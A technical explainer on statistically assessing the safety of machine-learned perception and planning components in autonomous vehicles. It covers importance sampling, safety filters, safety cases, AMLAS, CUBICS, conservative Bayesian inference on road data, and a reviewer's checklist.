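$$\hat P_{\text{crash}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x_i),$$

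where the indicator equals 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/q is the weight of the run. When a situation consists of many successive actions by other drivers, its weight is the product of the ratios for each action.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one real trip in 10,000, and testers make this happen in one simulated trip in ten. Each trip with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. If 20 of 1,000 simulated trips end in a crash, all after a cut-in, the estimated crash probability per trip is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling would take about a million trips to produce 20 crashes.

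This method speeds up testing only for failures that the testers expect. About 900 of the 1,000 trips had no cut-in, and none of those ended in a crash. By the usual bound of 3/n, the crash probability on such trips could still be as high as 0.33%, about 170 times the estimate. This matters because Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A safety case therefore needs an upper bound that allows for crashes the altered simulation has not produced. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a weighted estimator whose guarantee holds for a limited number of runs.

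### A crash rate for Autoware

Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often Autoware crashes in a simulation of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan with roundabouts, traffic lights and city streets. At each moment, the simulator looks for the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash. It multiplies the probability of each move a vehicle could make by the chance that the move would lead to a crash, which it estimates with a model of human driving in place of Autoware. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous moves more likely and lets the others drive normally.

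About 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours to run, gave an estimate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. The human rate in the study's Michigan data is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, about a thousand times lower. Autoware's planning software is largely hand-written, but the method would work the same way for a learned planner because it uses only the car's behaviour.

At one crash every 330 miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so testers could check the weighted estimate directly. They could not easily do this for a planner as safe as a human, because 100 crashes would take 33 million miles. The printed formula for the altered probabilities also needs correcting, because with the published setting of 3,000, the probabilities of a vehicle's possible moves add up to 3,000 instead of one. Every weight depends on these probabilities, so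 an assessor who wanted to rely on the crash rate would have to check the code.

The estimate also depends on how the simulated drivers behave. With only simulated humans driving, the crash rate was 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, very close to the real figure. But Liu and colleagues had adjusted the frequency of human errors in the simulation to match real crash statistics, so this agreement is not an independent test. Correctly predicting the crash rate of a town whose data were not used in the adjustment would be stronger evidence. Real drivers may also behave differently around a driverless car. If they cut in on it twice as often as the simulated drivers do, and these manoeuvres cause most of its crashes, the estimate will be about half the true rate, and running more laps will not correct it.

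Autoware received the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. Liu and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware around the test track among virtual vehicles and saw similar kinds of crash. This suggests that the simulator reproduces the ways Autoware fails, but they drove too few laps to confirm the crash rate.

The laps also exposed faults that a fixed list of scenarios could easily miss. In one roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid a merging car and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. In the other half of the assessment, Autoware had to avoid collisions in 14 standard situations and passed six. Liu and colleagues base the confidence level of a pass on the assumption that a car that passes one test will very probably pass similar ones. The roundabout fault shows that this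 assumption can fail when the cars' relative position changes slightly.

### Searching for failures

Some methods search for failures without estimating how often they happen. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a self-driving truck in simulated cut-in manoeuvres. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. They then used two learning algorithms to search for errors that would make it crash. One caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and the other in 3% of 300 runs.

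These percentages describe the search algorithms, so they do not belong in a fault tree. The algorithm that found more collisions mostly found similar ones, which relied on much less likely errors. The other algorithm's nine collisions were more varied. Warner and colleagues attribute five of them to the planner, because the truck could still have stopped, and classify the other four as unavoidable.

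They argue that a real sensor with errors no larger than the simulated ones should be at least as safe. But their model treats the error at each time step as independent, and real errors can persist. A badly mounted sensor might place the other vehicle too far ahead in every reading. In the model, the chance of 20 consecutive readings being too far ahead by more than one standard deviation is about 10⁻¹⁶, so random runs would almost never include this fault. Testers should add constant and slowly changing errors to the search.

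### Safety filters

If a team cannot show that a learned planner is safe enough, it can add a filter, a conventional program that checks the planner's commands and overrides the dangerous ones. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner et al., 2022) applies STPA to such a filter for a planned flight test. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. The filter keeps the two aircraft apart and within the permitted airspace, and a safety pilot on board can take over.

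The filter uses a safety margin h, which is positive while the aircraft is safe. It sends the command u that is closest to the network's command u₀ and satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}+\alpha(h)\ge 0,$$

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. If the network's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Other designs switch to a prepared manoeuvre and hand control back afterwards.

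For the braking car, h could be the distance to the pedestrian minus the car's stopping distance, which is 12 metres at 50 km/h. If the car is travelling at that speed 20 metres from the pedestrian, h is 8 metres and the planner may maintain the car's speed. At 12 metres, h is zero and the filter allows only full braking.

The STPA shows how a working filter can still send a dangerous command. A position report may be wrong, or one program may send a speed in feet per second when another expects knots. The calculation may take too long. If the crew switch the filter off and turn it back on when the aircraft are already too close, there may be no safe command left. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to reject implausible inputs and to alert the pilot when it cannot find a safe command. They leave acceptable rates of missed and needless interventions for the design stage, so an assessor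 will still need figures for the filter itself.

Wrong information about the surroundings is the hardest problem because the network and the filter receive the same reports. In the flight test, the safety pilot can look out of the window, but a driverless car has no one to do this. Suppose perception reports a pedestrian 15 metres ahead who is really 11.5 metres away. The filter calculates a margin of three metres, but the true margin is minus half a metre, so the car hits the pedestrian even though the filter followed its rule. If perception misses the pedestrian, the filter cannot calculate a margin at all. A check for implausible inputs will not catch this error, because an empty road is a plausible input.

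*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. The software it describes adopts a new plan only after verifying that the plan is safe, and otherwise keeps to one it verified earlier. The safety guarantee allows for uncertain tyre grip or air resistance, but assumes the software observes the vehicle's full state perfectly.

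A fault tree shows how much a filter can reduce risk. Suppose the planner gives a dangerous command on one demand in 1,000 and the filter fails to correct one such command in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both occur on one demand in a million. Now suppose a perception error causes both to fail on one demand in 10,000. The total probability of an uncorrected dangerous command is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, nearly all of it from perception errors. The filter greatly reduces the evidence needed about the planner, but the team still has to measure perception errors as carefully as before. Engineers can widen the margin to allow for a known error in distance, or give the filter its own sensor.

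Testers should run the planner with the filter off to see how much the car depends on it. They should also test with the filter on, because it can cause new problems, such as a sudden correction that puts the car in a position the planner has never seen, or needless braking in front of a lorry.

### End-to-end models

So far the assessor has been able to test perception and planning separately. In an end-to-end version of the braking car, one network would take in the camera and radar data and output the brake command. The fault tree would replace the separate lines for the camera and radar with the single event "the network does not command braking in time". The assessor could no longer assign a budget to the detector, because there would be no separate detector. The AND gate would also disappear, so an error in the network would be a single point of failure.

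*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls end-to-end systems modular if they keep recognisable stages and monolithic if they do not. A tester can measure how often the perception part of a modular system misses a pedestrian, but this may not be the rate needed for the fault tree, because the planning part may receive thousands of internal values besides the list of detected objects. It may therefore brake for a pedestrian who is not on the list, or ignore one who is.

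The team can instead set a budget for the car's behaviour and count late or missing brake commands in closed-loop tests that start with the raw sensor data. Simulating these tests requires realistic camera images as well as realistic traffic. A test track provides real images but allows few runs. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software against a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten tests. Five tests of each situation give a 95% upper bound of 45% on each failure rate, and that assumes the tests were a random sample of such encounters. Liu and colleagues instead chose them to cover different levels of risk, and present them only as a demonstration of the method.

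UniSTPA is a hazard analysis for modular end-to-end systems. Like DeepSTPA, it treats developers as controllers, and it divides the system's life into five stages: designing the scenarios, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. Kou and colleagues apply it to a motorway system that drives without constant supervision, although the driver must take over when asked. They list 14 unsafe control actions, including these:

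| Stage | Unsafe control action | A test that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario design | Developers omit vehicles weaving across each other at slip roads | Count such scenes in the training data, then simulate them |
| Training | Developers favour fast cruising over safe merging | Compare merging conflicts before and after changing the reward |
| Verification | The evaluator scores emergency manoeuvres too highly | Have people review a random sample of high-scoring manoeuvres |
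| Deployment | The system leaves its operational design domain without alerting the driver | Drive across the boundary and time the alert |

The last column is not part of UniSTPA, and some of the method's own requirements are harder to check. One is for a better network architecture for small moving objects, but it sets no target detection rate. Another is for a risk assessment algorithm trained by reinforcement learning, which would add one more learned component to assess. Kou and colleagues leave quantitative methods to future work. As with DeepSTPA, the evidence that UniSTPA improves on STPA is a table of its developers' own ratings.

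UniSTPA also needs visible modules, so it is less helpful for a monolithic network. The development stages still apply, but the analyst has no commands or information flows between modules to examine.

Kou and colleagues propose monitors that check the car's motion, perception and planned path while it drives. When a monitor finds a problem, the system can prompt the driver to take over, reduce its performance or shut down. A perception monitor's value depends on where it gets its information. If it reads the end-to-end model's own list of objects, it will miss any pedestrian who is not on that list. A monitor with its own sensor and detector that can also apply the brakes restores the fault tree's AND gate, and the assessor can again measure a detector's miss rate.

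## Reviewing the evidence and keeping it valid in service

The aircraft sign detector has a safety budget of one missed sign in 5,000, and a test of 15,000 encounters could show that it meets that budget. A safety case has to connect the budget to the test, so that a reviewer can trace a claim about the whole system down to a count of signs.

### From the system claim to the count

Dong and colleagues organise their safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. An argument supports a claim, usually by breaking it into smaller claims, until each rests on evidence a reviewer can inspect. If an argument depends on an assumption, the assumption becomes a side-claim and needs its own support.

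Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Nobody can test that directly, so the first argument replaces it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. A fault tree then divides the numerical requirements among the components. At the bottom is a claim that the component's error rate is within its budget, at a stated level of confidence. For the sign detector, the chain would look like this:

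| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| System claim | The system fails to warn the crew at most once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Component's budget | The detector misses at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs |
| Measured rate | No misses in 15,000 independent encounters, so at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence |
| Side-claim on the fault tree | The tree contains every important way for a warning to be missing, and its figures match the aircraft's use |
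| Side-claim on the test data | The encounters represent the airports, weather and light in which the aircraft will taxi |

The side-claims matter as much as the count. The budget assumes two signs per flight, so if the aircraft moves to routes with four, the budget per sign halves to 10⁻⁴ and the 15,000 encounters are only half the number the test needs. Dong and colleagues leave the side-claim on the fault tree undeveloped. They support the classification claim with their operational-profile reliability model, but a direct count can replace it without changing the rest of the structure.

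They count one input per object, the image in which the object first becomes large enough to matter, which prevents a team from counting 12 images of one sign as 12 trials. But a detector that recognises a pedestrian in that image and loses them at 15 metres would still count as a success, so for the braking car, the trial should be the whole approach.

### AMLAS

A low error rate is easier to believe if the developers can show how they obtained it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for producing that evidence during development. The same group describes it in a later journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The process has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage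 ends with an argument template that the team fills in. Paterson and colleagues criticise Dong and colleagues' template, among others, for not linking the safety case to the development process in this way.

Their worked example is a stop-sign detector. It must find a sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then translate all three into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

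That translation loses information because average precision combines missed and false detections. A detector that finds signs in 90% of images, never finds them in the other 10% and makes no false reports scores 0.90 and passes, although it misses signs in twice as many images as the first requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify the threshold against the original requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. Testing the three requirements separately would avoid the problem. The limit on false reports also needs review, because 1% of images at ten images a second is one false stop sign every ten seconds, and later software would have to filter out nearly all of them.

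AMLAS is stronger on data. Developers train the model on one set and compare candidates on a second. They have no access to a third set, for verification, until they consider the model ready for release. The verification set deliberately contains a larger share of hard cases than occurs in use, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. This helps find weaknesses, but it conflicts with the side-claim that the test data represent use. Weighting each condition's miss rate by its share of use, as before, resolves the conflict.

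AMLAS mainly covers perception and prediction components trained on labelled examples. Its developers plan to extend it to reinforcement learning, but for now a team with a learned planner has to adapt it.

### How an average rate expires

Suppose the braking car's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear conditions and one in 100 in night rain. Its average miss rate depends on how much of its driving takes place in night rain. If pedestrians are equally common in both conditions, the figures are:

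| Share of driving in night rain | Contribution of clear conditions | Contribution of night rain | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |

The car is within its budget of 10⁻³ in the first row and at twice that budget in the second. A wet winter could move it from one row to the other.

A safety case that gives only the average of 6 × 10⁻⁴ does not show this. If it gives both rates, the team can calculate that the budget is met as long as night rain makes up no more than about 9% of driving. The car can record that share from its clock, headlights and wipers, without anyone checking whether the detector was right.

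### CUBICS

In August 2026, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, proposed a way to estimate such rates separately and keep them up to date. The team picks features of the surroundings, such as rain, wind and time of day, and treats each combination as a situation with its own failure probability. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated probability of success is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2},$$

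and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), which shrinks as data arrive. New data can come from shadow mode, in which the component processes real sensor data but controls nothing. CUBICS then combines the estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles and stayed least certain in the rarest situations. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. Herd and colleagues then applied it to a YOLOv12 detector on images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The results for people include these:

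| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector did much worse in fog than its overall figure suggests. Herd and colleagues say that performance in fog looks adequate but more data are needed, which understates the problem. If the detector found people in fog as often as it does overall, it would find five or fewer out of 22 only about six times in 100,000. That calculation treats the 22 people as independent trials, though several of them may appear in the same photograph. Herd and colleagues suggest either collecting more data or keeping the system out of fog until someone has tested it there. Even with the uncertainty in the calculation,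 the second option is safer.

CUBICS also produces an overall estimate, which is again 0.653 but with 21 times the uncertainty. The weights come from the same images as the results, so the weighted average is arithmetically the same number with the same sampling error. The extra uncertainty comes from subjective logic, the rules CUBICS uses to combine estimates. Herd and colleagues present the overall estimate as more honest, but an assessor should not treat the extra uncertainty as a confidence bound and will find the separate rows more useful.

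The way CUBICS handles doubt about the situation also needs care. If the car's sensors put the chance of night rain at 20% when the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.2 of a miss to night rain and 0.8 to clear conditions. But a miss is itself a clue. With the miss rates in the earlier example, the probability that it happened in night rain is

$$\frac{0.2\times10^{-2}}{0.2\times10^{-2}+0.8\times10^{-4}}\approx 0.96.$$

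The update therefore makes night rain look safer than it is. Having people label the conditions of each miss would fix this, and misses should be rare enough to make that practical.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Ten features with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most with hardly any data. Old observations count as much as new ones, so confidence in an estimate can stay high after performance has drifted. The overall estimate also leaves out situations nobody thought to define.

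### Learning from road data

Field data can also support a claim about the whole vehicle, but doing this only by counting accidents takes a long time. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least that safe takes 275 million miles of driving without a fatal accident.

Bayesian methods can reduce this figure by using what the assessor knew before collecting road data. The assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible accident rates, and then updates it with the data. But an assessor can rarely justify a whole distribution, and its exact shape strongly affects the answer when there are few or no accidents.

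Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to get round this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then searches all the priors consistent with that statement and uses the least favourable one. Without any accidents, this prior puts the 90% exactly at the design goal ε and the other 10% just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. If θ is the prior confidence, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is approximately

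$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles needed without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

At best, the method reduces the required driving by three quarters. But the assessor in the last row was already 90% confident before any driving, and the 69 million miles raise that confidence by only five percentage points. A reviewer should spend most of the time on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods.

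If fatal accidents occur during testing, the conservative method requires more miles than a uniform prior instead of fewer. Zhao and colleagues consider a test with 43 fatal accidents and a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers. Supporting that claim takes 6.4 billion miles with an ordinary uniform prior and 79 billion with the conservative method. The least favourable prior now places the 90% belief that the car met its goal at a fatality rate so low that 43 accidents would be almost impossible, so the accidents count heavily against that belief.

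Field logs need enough detail to support this kind of reasoning. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by overlooking a danger or by intervening needlessly. If it fails once and the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred, the assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough further decisions without a failure. If the log does record the type, an assessor with the same prior knowledge may not regain that confidence after any number of good decisions, because that knowledge doesn't rule out that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. Leaving out the detail therefore makes the assessment more optimistic. With evidence for a minimum rate of each type of failure, the assessor can regain confidence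 even when the log records the type.

If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, it can be hard to establish whether the danger was real. Salako and Muhammad describe using simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, but they caution that the result depends on the simulation model.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A car in service cannot count the pedestrians it fails to detect, because it has no other record of them. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) discusses this problem for a pedestrian at a crosswalk and suggests indirect measures. Some describe the conditions, such as weather, time of day and speed. Others estimate the network's uncertainty, for example by running several separately trained networks and measuring how much they disagree.

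Disagreement among the networks can reveal an image unlike anything in the training data, but it is a poor way to detect mistakes that the networks share. If no training image showed a person lying in the road, all the networks may classify the road as empty. A monitor can also raise an alarm on an unusual image that the detector handles correctly.

To give a monitor credit in the fault tree, the team has to measure how many of the detector's actual misses the monitor catches. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 100, the monitor raises an alarm on 60% of those misses, and each alarm slows the car enough to prevent a collision. The rate of dangerous misses falls to four in 1,000. If the monitor also raises an alarm for 5% of the pedestrians that the detector finds, it slows the car unnecessarily about eight times for every miss it catches. The team cannot use a success rate measured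 on artificially odd images, such as photographs of animals, in place of the 60%.

Paterson and colleagues call this online monitoring and pair it with offline monitoring, in which people periodically review whether the safety requirements themselves are still right. In one project, a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer identified diseased samples correctly but did not mark all the diseased tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included that error, so a monitor that checked only for the listed errors would have missed it.

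### What survives retraining

When developers retrain a detector, the list of failure modes and the safety budget usually remain valid because they depend on the car and its use, but the miss rate was measured on the old model. The more confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse, the more the old evidence supports it.

Zhao and colleagues calculate this for a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, enough for the old version's claim:

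| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt requires 19 million miles. The figure in the last row exceeds the 69 million miles needed to assess a car from scratch, because that assessment starts with 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal, whereas here the assessor has that confidence only in the old version. If the team can justify that confidence in the new version directly, assessing it from scratch takes fewer miles than the last row requires.

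*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Even this may be too generous. The paper reports a worst-case confidence of 0.844 with no winter data and 200 summer scenarios, but a prior that puts 80% of its probability at the reference rate and 20% just above the target satisfies all the paper's constraints and gives a lower confidence of 0.827. The paper leaves changes to the car's software to future work.

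Retesting perception on recorded data is cheaper than driving again. If the team keeps its 15,000 recorded sign encounters sealed, it can run each new version on them and get a new count within days. This works because the detector's output does not change what the camera recorded, whereas a planner's decisions change what happens next. The recordings also stop being a valid test if the developers learn from the results. Once they have retrained the network on the misses, a perfect score on the same recordings shows only that it has learned those recordings.

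A perception system's behaviour can change without retraining. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues compress the network to fit the car's computer by storing its parameters less precisely. This can alter the network's outputs, so they repeat the verification tests on the installed version. The same caution applies to a new camera, a different reporting threshold or a change to the tracking software.

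### A reviewer's checks

Suppose the makers of the braking car submit this claim: the camera misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, with 95% confidence, because it missed none of 3,000 in testing. A reviewer can work through it in this order:

1. **Find the measurement behind the budget.** The reviewer asks for the number of trials, the number of misses and the test records. The sign of failure is a rate in the fault tree that leads back only to a target or to another calculation.
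2. **Count the independent trials.** If the 3,000 are images of 60 pedestrians, there are 60 trials and the upper bound is about 5%. The sign of failure is a number of trials that grows with the camera's frame rate. Where some dependence is unavoidable, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* offers a conservative Bayesian treatment. <br>
3. **Find out who used the test data.** The reviewer compares the dates of the tests with the training log. The sign of failure is a threshold chosen on the test data, or a score that improved after developers had studied the errors.
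4. **Break the trials down by condition.** If 5% of the 3,000 pedestrians appeared in night rain, the claim for night rain rests on 150 trials and its upper bound is 2%. The sign of failure is a condition inside the operational design domain with few trials or none.
5. **Look for shared causes.** The reviewer lists what the camera and radar have in common, such as power, mounting, tracking software and blocked views. The sign of failure is a fault tree that multiplies their miss rates although nobody has counted how often both missed the same pedestrian.
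6. **Compare the tested model with the installed one.** A checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the two are identical. The sign of failure is any difference in the model, its settings or the software around it without a repeat test.

The last check takes minutes, so a reviewer with little time may want to do it first.

Some failed checks can be resolved without a new test campaign. If nobody has tested night rain, the makers can remove it from the operational design domain and have the system warn the driver and switch itself off when the wipers run after dark. If the installed network is a compressed copy, running it on sealed recordings may show whether the earlier test results still apply. But if the 3,000 trials turn out to involve only 60 pedestrians, recalculation cannot supply the missing evidence, and the makers have to record more people.
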